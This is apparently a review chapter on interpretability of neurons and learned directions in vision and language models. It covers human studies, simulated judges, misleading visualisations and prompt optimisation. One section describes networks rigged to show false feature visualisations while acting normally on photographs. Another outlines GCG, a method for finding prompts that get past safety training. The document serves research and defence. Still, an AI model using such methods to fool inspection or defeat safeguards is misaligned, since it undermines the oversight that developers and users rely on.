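Testing every channel of GoogLeNet in this way would cost about 25,000 dollars. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with a formula, which let them score directions as well as channels. Their interpretability index for a direction v is

II(v) = the average of sim(x(j), x(k)) over pairs of top images

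where the top images are the five photographs that score highest on v. The similarity measure, sim, compares two images by the activations they produce in a separate image classifier.

They applied the index to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, with each of its 256 channels averaged over positions. To find new directions, they clustered the photographs' activation vectors with k-means and used the centre of each cluster. These directions scored higher than the channels and higher than directions from several other methods, including non-negative matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder.

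Klindt and colleagues tested the similarity measure on questions from the 2023 experiment. They calculated which of the two new photographs was more similar to the references and compared the answer with participants' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best result was 0.71. Agreement was good only for early layers, so they restricted the rest of their analysis to one of these. Because participants had judged only channels, the check supports the similarity measure but does not directly test the cluster directions.

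The index may also favour clusters by design. K-means groups photographs with similar activations, and the index gives higher scores to photographs with similar activations in another classifier. Clusters already had an advantage over channels in an untrained network, so that advantage can't be evidence that the clusters are concepts the network has learned. Training did change what the top images had in common, from mostly colour to more often the class of object.

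Klindt and colleagues also put channels on the same scale and added them in pairs. Many of the sums had a lower index than the better channel in the pair, although a fair number had a higher one. This is weaker evidence against mixing channels than it seems, because if all three indices were independent draws from the same distribution, the sum would have the highest index only a third of the time.

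Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, simulated the whole task instead, using a similarity measure tuned to human judgements. For each new photograph q, they calculated how much closer it was to the strongly activating references E⁺ than to the weakly activating ones E⁻:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

where s is the average similarity to a set of references. The simulated judge is likely to be right when Δ is larger for the strongly activating photograph than for the other. Suppose the strong photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and the weak one 0.4 and 0.5. The values of Δ are then 0.3 and −0.1, so the judge would probably choose correctly. A unit's score is the average probability of a correct choice over 20 such questions.

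This score tracks human accuracy much better. The correlation across individual units was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in the human data. They also tested the score on units that nobody had judged yet, picking the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks. The 236 new participants found the high-scoring units easy and the low-scoring ones hard.

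The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to have lower averages. Much of the difference between networks came from how many units scored near chance. Wider layers tended to score higher, as one would expect from superposition, though the researchers note that width may be correlated with other factors, such as depth.

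In a first exploratory test on vision models, they also compared a network's own units with the entries of two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference. This seems to contradict the earlier result from the interpretability index, but the two studies used different similarity measures and fitted directions with different methods. People did not judge the learned directions in either study.

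### Neurons against dictionary directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues asked people to judge both neurons (by which the paper means channels) and dictionary directions. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments on two convolutional classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks. Each participant answered 40 questions about either neurons or dictionary directions.

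The design pairs each neuron with one direction from the same layer, with 80 pairs for each network. For each pair, the researchers did the following:

1. From the 50,000 photographs in a standard validation set, they took the 2,500 that activated the neuron most and the 400 that activated it least.
2. They used CRAFT, the factorisation method, to fit ten directions to the layer's activations for the neuron's top 300 photographs.
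3. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across those 300 photographs.
4. They ranked the same 2,900 photographs by that direction.

They then drew nine strongly activating references from the top 150 photographs in each ranking. To check that the directions mattered to the network, they estimated how sensitive the class scores were to each neuron and each direction. Sensitivity to the two did not differ significantly in ResNet50, and in VGG16 the scores were slightly more sensitive to the directions, so the classifier did not ignore these readable directions.

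The first experiment used the original task, and in one question participants could choose the correct answer without knowing what the neuron responded to. The weakly activating references showed that the neuron was not a monkey detector, so participants could rule out the photograph of a monkey. For the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating references from the same object categories as the strongly activating ones, or from broader categories where there were too few. If the strongly activating references show dogs, the weakly activating ones should show dogs too, so the participant has to find some other difference.

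| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

Each accuracy has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, and all three differences are statistically significant. The differences in how often people recognise the pattern are larger than the differences in accuracy, because half of all guesses are right. If people recognise the pattern in a share k of the questions and guess the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. In the second experiment, k is 52 per cent for neurons and 70 per cent for directions.

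Matching the categories nearly doubled the difference in accuracy between directions and neurons for ResNet50. Accuracy on neurons fell by 2.6 points, which fits the idea that guessing by category had made neurons look clearer than they were. Accuracy on directions rose by 1.6 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

After looking through the questions, Colin and colleagues concluded that the control had been only partly successful. It is hardest to apply to units that respond to something specific to one category. A detector for fish scales, for example, will have few fish among the 400 photographs that activate it least, so the references have to come from a broader category, and a participant may still be able to answer by picking the fish. Such units are probably most common in deep layers, where people also did best with dictionary directions. Accuracy rose with depth for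 directions in both networks, but not significantly for neurons. Some of the advantage of directions in deep layers could therefore arise because they follow object categories more closely than neurons do.

### Which network is easier to interpret?

The experiments also show that the choice of basis can affect a comparison between networks. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when judged by dictionary directions, scoring 85.1 per cent against 81.5. The difference wasn't significant when they were judged by neurons, with ResNet50 at 76.2 per cent and VGG16 at 77.1.

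A better test is whether the gap between the networks changes with the basis. ResNet50 is 3.6 points ahead on directions and 0.9 behind on neurons, a change of 4.5 points. If we treat the four groups as independent, the published margins combine to about 3 points, so the change is unlikely to be due to who took part. However, those margins reflect only differences between participants, and another sample of 80 neurons from each network could shift the result further.

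This matters for the earlier comparisons, which all ranked networks by their own units. With the simulated judge, VGG16 had scored 89.3 per cent and ResNet50 87.4. The finding that newer networks are no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet may likewise hold for their channels but not for other directions in the same layers. Two networks are too few to show how often a change of basis would alter the ranking.

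Colin and colleagues explain the difference by superposition. If ResNet50 packs more features into each layer, its individual neurons should be more mixed, and its dictionary directions should be spread over more neurons. They measured the spread of a direction d in a layer with p neurons as

H(d) = (√p − |d|₁/|d|₂) / (√p − 1)

where |d|₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and |d|₂ is the length of the vector. With four neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) has an H of 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) has 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so the directions in ResNet50 were indeed somewhat less aligned with single neurons.

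Spread-out directions alone don't establish superposition, though, because batch normalisation could also cause them. ResNet50 uses batch normalisation and the original VGG16 doesn't. In the AlexNet experiments by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, it reduced the number of concept detectors. If it also makes features in ResNet50 less likely to align with single neurons, the network's neurons would be harder to interpret than its directions even without superposition.

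### How far the result reaches

Participants in these three experiments saw only photographs, so the result applies directly to feature visualisation with dataset examples. The advantage of dictionary directions may be larger or smaller for optimised images. Optimisation could make a mixed neuron look clearer by hiding some of its facets, but it could also add neighbouring features to the image for a dictionary direction.

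The way Colin and colleagues fitted the directions also limits what we can conclude. They built a small dictionary for each neuron from that neuron's own top photographs, then kept the most common of its ten directions. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, its reference images will show both, while those for the chosen direction may show only cats. It isn't surprising that people find the second set more coherent. The researchers had good reasons to choose the most common direction, since a random one might have captured only noise and the most influential one would have favoured the dictionary. But they didn't test the other nine, and explaining the whole neuron would require several of them. They leave dictionaries fitted to a layer's full activations for future work.

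The last step narrows the comparison further because it takes the direction's references only from photographs that were already among the 2,500 strongest or the 400 weakest for the neuron. The direction's strongest references therefore probably scored well on both the neuron and the direction, and its top images in the full dataset might look different.

A useful control would be to sort a neuron's top photographs into groups and show participants only the largest group, without introducing a new direction. Dreyer and colleagues did something close to this in *PURE*. If accuracy rose as much as it did with dictionary directions, the improvement would come from showing fewer kinds of image at once, and the neuron could remain the unit of analysis.

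None of the three experiments included random directions. They show that people found certain fitted directions clearer than neurons, but not whether neurons are clearer than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. The rotation experiments suggest that they are, at least for concepts on a list. Running the same task on random directions would test this without a list. It would also help interpret the difference of 4 to 9 points. If random directions scored 60 per cent, neurons would be closer to dictionary directions than to random ones. Neurons would have almost no advantage over random directions if those scored 75 per cent.

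Colin and colleagues define interpretability as visual coherence, meaning that people can recognise a common pattern in the top images and find it again in new ones. A coherent set of images doesn't guarantee a correct account of the unit. The references came from the top 150 of 50,000 photographs, or 0.3 per cent, and participants never had to predict how a neuron or a direction responds to the other photographs. In the 2023 experiment, accuracy on channels dropped sharply when the test photographs were only slightly less extreme, and units that were easy to judge at the extremes didn't reliably stay easy. Nobody has repeated the comparison between neurons and dictionary directions with these less extreme photographs.

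## Tests of whether extreme examples mislead

A network uses a unit's weak and moderate responses as well as its strongest ones, and the weaker ones are far more common. An optimised image shows only the strongest response the search could reach, and the top nine photographs cover a tiny part of the unit's range. Two studies tested how well such extremes describe the rest of a unit's behaviour, one with optimised images in vision networks and the other with real sentences in a language model.

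### Networks that show false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first asked whether a network could behave normally on photographs and still produce unrelated visualisations. They started with two outputs of GoogLeNet, F for feathers and D for doughnuts. They then built a new output, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut. A small extra classifier outputs E, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of the visualisation search. The new output is

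A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where k is larger than any activation. Suppose k is 100 and an input has D = 2 and F = 9. If the input is a photograph, the first term is 0 and the second is 9, so A equals F. If the input comes from the search, the first term is 2 and the second is 0, so A equals D. The search therefore heads for a doughnut from the first step.

The classifier correctly classified 99.49 per cent of new images. Geirhos and colleagues gave every last-layer output a false visualisation in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A small change to the circuit could make an output show the Mona Lisa.

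A second method needs no classifier, because optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added a term to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50 that stays at zero for photographs and dominates at higher activations. All 512 units then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy didn't change. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) have since shown in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that visualisations can mislead even in a network with its original architecture, and they propose a defence.

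Choosing another basis would not protect against the second method. The altered layer gives the same activations for photographs as before, so a dictionary fitted to photographs would contain the same directions. An optimised image for one of those directions could still show the false pattern.

### Two paths through an ordinary network

Most networks contain no such circuits. Geirhos and colleagues built them to show that a unit can treat photographs and optimised images differently, and then looked for the same difference in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They used class outputs because we know what each one should respond to.

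One test used rank correlation to compare the activations that different images produced in each layer, for ten random classes. The results were rescaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A visualisation of the "cat" output should score close to 1 if it uses the same features as photographs of cats. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored about 0, so their activations were no more similar to those of photographs of their own class than the activations of photographs from different classes are to each other. The similarity rose only in the last third.

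Optimised images look unlike any photograph, so they might score badly just because they are unfamiliar. The researchers checked this with NINCO, a set of photographs containing none of the classes GoogLeNet had learned. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class still resembled each other much more than a visualisation resembled photographs of its class.

The comparison covers every position and channel, so differences in layout also lower the similarity. Some of the gap may therefore come from the spatial averaging in GoogLeNet's class logits, which favours repeated fragments.

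An optimised image can be informative even if the network doesn't process it along the same path as natural images. Photographs of cows often contain grass, and a visualisation that correctly leaves out the grass will match them less well. Conversely, Geirhos and colleagues point out that a grass detector would pass their test if its visualisation showed realistic cows standing on grass. But missing backgrounds alone can't easily explain a score near zero in the middle layers, because those layers should also respond to parts of the object itself.

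*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the test with a different kind of search. It starts from a photograph and maximises

activation − λ · (distance from the photograph's activations in an earlier layer)

With a moderate penalty weight λ, the images were on average more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. With λ at zero, the images drifted away from the natural path again. The penalty partly guarantees a good score, since it keeps the activations close to those of a real photograph. A natural path doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. When the researchers increased the "school bus" output for a photograph of an iguana, bus features appeared in the image, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original.

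In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replace maximisation with a method that adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. They also give more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, so that grass doesn't appear in the picture for a bird's beak. The resulting picture is more natural, but for hidden units it still shows the top of the unit's activation range, because the reference images are the patches that activate the unit most.

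Both path tests used class outputs. Hidden units would need a different standard of comparison, because a channel can have several facets. If cats and cars both activate a channel, photographs of cats may activate it through different paths than photographs of cars.

### What the highest point reveals

Suppose we know which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. If we guess that its response to any other input is halfway between the two, we will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even if we know that the function consists of linear pieces or that it never decreases. We can't even be sure whether a response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

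Two simple units show why. Each has two inputs, x for fur and y for metal, which can take any value from 0 to 1:

f = 0.1 + 0.9x − 0.1y
g = 0.9 + 0.1x − 0.9y

| Input | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Fur, no metal | 1 | 1 |
| Metal, no fur | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Units f and g both respond most strongly to fur without metal and least to metal without fur, but f mainly detects fur and g mainly detects the absence of metal. Because the two units share the same extreme images, a reader can't tell them apart from those images alone.

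Prediction becomes possible with enough knowledge about the function, for example that its response can change only slowly as the input changes. For linear units, such as first-layer filters, a limit on the overall size of the image can also help, because the best image is then proportional to the weights.

The theorem covers only the worst case and doesn't establish how often trained networks contain such misleading units. People predict responses from optimised images better than chance, at least when the test photographs come from the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that simpler units may be easier to interpret. Among 84 GoogLeNet units, people did better on those where the search direction changed less over the first steps (the rank correlation between the angle of change and people's scores was −0.36). A second measure of simplicity showed no relationship with the scores, and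 Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### One neuron on several datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a related problem with dataset examples. BERT is an early transformer language model whose final layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for a marker token. The researchers used this vector to represent the whole sentence. They call each number a neuron, although it is a coordinate of the layer's output rather than a hidden value in an MLP block. They took 624,712 sentences from four datasets and ranked the sentences in each dataset separately.

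The top sentences for neuron 221 from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. In those from novels, characters took out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these lists by itself would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences, two people to a set, without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

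| Sentences shown | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences fitting the pattern, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 sets | 2 | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 sets | 6 | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 4 of 29 sets | 11 | 5.1 |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had reported much the same for images in 2013, but this study added counts and a control. Both results are compatible with Network Dissection, which uses more than the top few examples. The BERT coordinates also belong to the residual stream, whose axes have no special status in theory, and the samples were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

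Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that each dataset covers its own region of the activation space. A linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy, so the sentences furthest along one direction lie in different parts of that space for each dataset.

A second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The top sentences for a direction may therefore come from one cluster and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't measure that topic. To test this, the researchers checked how closely the distances between top sentences matched the distances between nearest neighbours. The match was better for directions with a pattern than for those without (0.026 compared with 0.010). Both figures are low on a scale that runs to 1, so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

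The third is that people see patterns too readily. The annotators differed greatly, from 0.56 patterns per direction to 1.6.

BERT has some directions with a more general meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five equal groups by how strongly they activated each neuron, then counted how often common words appeared in each group. On any one dataset, the count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs had a steady trend on all four datasets, but in about five sixths of these the trend had the same direction every time, compared with one in eight if the four trends were unrelated. These consistent trends are hard to see in a list of top sentences, because a sentence usually combines several concepts.

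### Why a better basis doesn't solve the problem

The theorem applies to channels, random directions and dictionary entries because each is a function that a neural network computes from its input. Changing the basis changes the function, but you still can't predict the rest of it from its highest point alone.

Suppose a unit is active for 10,000 photographs. The 100 that activate it most strongly all show dogs, but only half of the other 9,900 do. Someone who sees only the top nine will call the unit a dog detector, although 4,950 of the photographs that activate it contain no dog. This can happen with a channel or with a learned direction.

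The choice of unit affects what we should expect at activations below the maximum. A polysemantic channel may show its other facets at these levels. Moderate responses to a random direction can come from many combinations of channels. A sparse dictionary entry has the advantage of fewer moderate responses to explain, because it is zero for most inputs, but its weak activations may still represent something different from its strong ones. Class outputs were the units that failed the path test, even though they have the clearest intended meaning of any unit.

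Choosing the most striking directions makes the problem worse. Suppose we score every direction by how coherent its top images look, and half of the variation in these scores comes from which images happen to be in the dataset. A direction that scores two standard deviations above average can then be expected to score only one standard deviation above average on new images. A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain many that score highly by chance. In the BERT study, even random sets of sentences showed an agreed pattern 14 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 1,400 of 10,000 meaningless directions would appear meaningful.

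In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare this to the problem of testing many hypotheses at once. A fixed rule for choosing units lets readers check how the units were selected, but it doesn't make those units typical. For example, Chiaburu and colleagues removed rarely active dictionary entries and then explained the 200 with the highest average activation, so their scores apply to the most active part of each dictionary.

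### Looking below the peak

The simplest remedy is to sample a unit's whole range of activations. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested what one part of that range adds. They trained sparse autoencoders on two vision transformers and gave an AI model different kinds of evidence about an autoencoder entry. The model then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the entry more, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The photographs were similar overall but differed greatly in how much they activated the entry.

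The researchers ran the test on three collections of bird and car photographs and one of general photographs. The table shows averages over the eight combinations of collection and network.

| Evidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written description based on top images | 63.6% |
| Top images | 66.8% |
| Top images and interventions | 67.5% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 71.7% |
| All three kinds | 72.7% |

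Low-activation images added about five points, and interventions about one. A photograph of a similar bird that doesn't activate the entry is easy to find and rules out many wrong descriptions. But the test pairs contrasted strongly, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could rank photographs from the middle of the activation range.

If every photograph in a dataset shows a bird on a branch, sampling a unit's full range of activations won't show whether it responds to the bird or the branch. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend checking an interpretation on more than one dataset. Random directions should be tested the same way, because a pattern that appears equally often for them is not evidence about the chosen basis.

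### Intervening on the unit

Researchers can also change a unit's activation and observe the effect. Gu and colleagues weaken or strengthen a dictionary entry inside the network, then use a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image. Judging by its top images, one entry could represent pale tail feathers, a raised tail or a bird in flight. Strengthening the entry made the tail whiter, which suggested that it represents the colour.

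In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model a blank white image, add one entry's direction to the activations at every position and ask the model to describe what it sees. For one entry, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the intervention led to a description of dense branches with dark berries.

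The researchers examined the 300 entries for which the two methods differed most. In Google's Gemma 3, descriptions based on top images described a background as an animal in 125 cases, even with a heatmap marking the active regions. Descriptions based on the intervention never did so. Covering the inactive regions reduced the errors to 23, so cropping the photographs can solve much of this problem. Because the researchers selected these entries for disagreement, the error rate over the whole dictionary is probably lower.

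Interventions alone produced worse descriptions overall than top images with heatmaps. To test a description, the researchers generated images from it and measured how often one of these images activated the entry more than a random photograph did. In Gemma 3, this happened 68 per cent of the time for descriptions from interventions, 79 per cent for those from top images with heatmaps, and 84 per cent for those that used both. But the combined method still mistook backgrounds for animals in 116 of the 300 difficult cases. Random vectors of the same length did much worse than the real directions, so the descriptions weren't just what the model would produce for any disturbance.

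Strengthening a unit shows how it affects later layers, whereas an optimised image or a top photograph is evidence about which inputs activate it. A unit's effect can differ from what activates it, especially for dictionary entries, whose encoder and decoder directions aren't the same. To test what activates a unit, a researcher has to change the input, for instance by removing the bird and leaving the branch.

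An intervention can also fail to produce anything useful. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes an image-generator entry whose optimised images and dataset examples both showed human figures, but strengthening it mostly produced plain grey-blue images. This is weak evidence against the original interpretation, because the intervention may have pushed the activations outside their normal range. Gu and colleagues checked their interventions by passing the reconstructed image back through the network. For entries fitted to single patches, the activation had moved in the intended direction only 64 per cent of the time.

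Researchers disagree about how far to trust interventions on directions. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of these methods can create interpretability illusions of their own. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out reasonable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Joshi and colleagues hold more generally that a successful intervention supports a claim about the inputs and changes tested. It doesn't establish that the unit has the same effect on other inputs, or that no other unit could produce that effect.

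## Studies of neurons and directions in language models

The same question about units arises for language models, but their inputs are harder to optimise. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, whereas a prompt consists of tokens, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

### Searching for a prompt

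A language model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. Points between the embeddings correspond to no text, but the model can still compute with them, so the objective f has a gradient there. This gives an estimate of what would happen if one token replaced another:

estimated change in f = (e_new − e_old) · ∂f/∂e

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that get past a model's safety training, uses the estimate as follows:

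1. Start from a random prompt and compute the estimate for every possible replacement.
2. Make a few dozen copies of the prompt, each with one token replaced by a token that has a good estimate.
3. Run the copies through the model, keep the one with the highest objective and return to step 1.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. If f changes by 3s − 4s² as s goes from 0 (the old token) to 1 (the new one), the gradient at s = 0 predicts that f will rise by 3, but the full replacement lowers it by 1.

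Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted GCG to feature visualisation. They wanted prompts that read like text, so they maximised

f(t) − λ · (average surprise per token)

where t is the prompt and the surprise is the cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the model itself finds each next token. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps several prompts with different values of λ, from fluent ones with moderate activations to garbled ones with high activations. They used it on neurons, output logits and arbitrary directions, so the choice of axis is as open for text as it is for images.

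Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested these methods on 486 entries from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Their method first builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them with replacements like those in GCG. It keeps three groups of prompts apart so that one early success doesn't take over the search. It reached a higher activation than GCG for 70 per cent of the entries and than EPO for 79 per cent. The comparison puts EPO at a disadvantage because EPO also optimises for fluency, while the score counts only activation.

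Cardoso and colleagues also found that local peaks are a serious problem. When they ran GCG several times from the same prompt, the highest and lowest results typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation in the dataset. Replacements with good gradient estimates were hardly more likely to raise the activation than others, although they produced more of the large gains. If GCG finds only a weakly activating prompt, the search may therefore simply have failed.

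### Which token to measure

In these models, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. Cardoso and colleagues measured the activation at the last token, which is the equivalent of the single-neuron objective in an image.

Other choices would rank texts differently. Suppose one five-token text produces activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, and another produces 2 at every token. The first text has the higher maximum (8 against 2), but the second has the higher average (2 against 1.6) and the higher value at the last token (2 against 0).

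The search procedure can also create repetition. If a dictionary entry is active only for the word "foo", a search that can only add tokens at the end tends to produce "foo foo foo", because the measured position moves with each added token. Someone who saw that prompt might think the entry detects repeated words. Cardoso and colleagues reduced the problem by also letting the search insert tokens in the middle.

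They also optimised prompts for two entries together. A plain sum has the weakness that the black-and-white mosaic objective had, since activations of 10 and 0 score as much as 5 and 5. They used this instead:

(f₁^0.1 + f₂^0.1)^10

With this formula, activations of 10 and 0 still score 10, but activations of 5 and 5 score 5,120, so the search is strongly biased towards prompts that activate both entries. It worked for pairs in which one entry responds to a particular word and the other to a broad topic, such as the Marvel films. Two entries that each need a different word at the last position can't both be highly active there.

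### Do the prompts have to make sense?

Without a fluency penalty, GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. The penalty is meant to reduce this, just as regularisers penalise noise in images, but Cardoso and colleagues found that stronger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 entries on how clearly they showed the entry's pattern, using a scale from 1 to 5. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. GCG prompts with higher activations got better ratings (a correlation of 0.65), and nearly all of those with higher activations than anything in the dataset were interpretable.

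Images optimised without a penalty are much less readable. Perhaps text depends less on a penalty because even a garbled prompt consists of real pieces of words, whereas most grids of pixels resemble nothing. However, the raters had already seen each entry's explanation and top dataset examples, so they were judging whether a prompt contained a pattern they knew about, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt.

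Tigges and colleagues instead had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. Text written from these descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is a demanding test of a description, but it covers only the neuron's strongest activations.

### Neurons with two ends

The neurons in this dispute are the hidden units of MLP blocks, and in most recent models they are gated. Each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream x and multiplies them:

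g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x
a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, so g acts as a gate. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. With g = −3 and u = 2, it is about −0.3.

A gated neuron can have strong positive or strong negative activations, and the two can have different triggers. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that strong positive activations select for the sum of the two weight vectors and strong negative ones for their difference. Because these two directions are nearly at right angles, Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features. Cammarata likewise counts "poles", where a pole is one end of a neuron's range. A search that only maximises the activation misses the negative pole.

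### Circuits made of neurons

Part of the case for neurons is a correction to earlier comparisons with learned features. An MLP block computes hidden activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce an output for the residual stream. Only the hidden activations are a privileged basis, not the output coordinates. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), earlier work on circuits used the output coordinates as its "neurons", which made neurons look worse than they are.

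They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the score m is the difference between the two logits. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4.6 and nothing 1, the faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the preference should disappear.

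Circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than comparably faithful circuits made of output coordinates. With a better method for estimating each unit's influence, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, which is roughly the number of SAE features needed. This fits the theory of privileged bases and suggests that rotation tests might favour native axes more clearly for MLP neurons than they did for the residual stream.

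Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this example they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

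This is strong evidence that some neurons have a clear role, but weaker evidence about neurons in general, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions. A small circuit can also contain neurons with more than one role. If a neuron helps with agreement in one sentence and with chemistry in another, a test on agreement won't reveal the second role.

### What a neuron adds

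Cammarata makes a much broader claim. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related ones, while 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He says the share with one main job depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure, but the models and tools have changed since then.

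One reason for the higher figure is that a neuron can look mixed by its inputs and simple by its output. The MLP block adds

a(x) · w

to the residual stream for each neuron, where a(x) is the neuron's activation for the text x and w is a fixed vector. Different texts change the size and sign of the contribution, but it always lies along the same line. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron responds to the Titanic and also seems to have unrelated jobs. Many of these turned out to be cases in which the word "boat" was about to follow. The tool had judged only the text before the activation, so it missed them.

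Shone and Dunlap describe an even clearer case in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases, it makes "John" more likely. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name. The gate is open only for this neuron's negative activations, so a search for its highest activation would also miss them.

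The two ways of judging can disagree in the other direction too. The second row of this table is hypothetical:

| What activates the neuron | What it adds | Judged by inputs | Judged by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password cracking and the Gospels | "John" | Mixed | One meaning |
| Texts about cats | "cat" and "Tuesday" | One meaning | Mixed |

Shone and Dunlap looked for cases like the second row and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, so it doesn't show that 99 per cent of neurons add only related concepts. A neuron that adds one concept at its positive end and an unrelated one at its negative end wouldn't be counted, because it never adds both at once.

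People can usually read a neuron's output vector as a single concept. This is more informative than the fact that the vector is fixed. Each SAE entry also has a fixed output vector, its decoder direction, so having one doesn't by itself show that neurons are special. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, which answers the worry that each layer encodes meaning in its own way.

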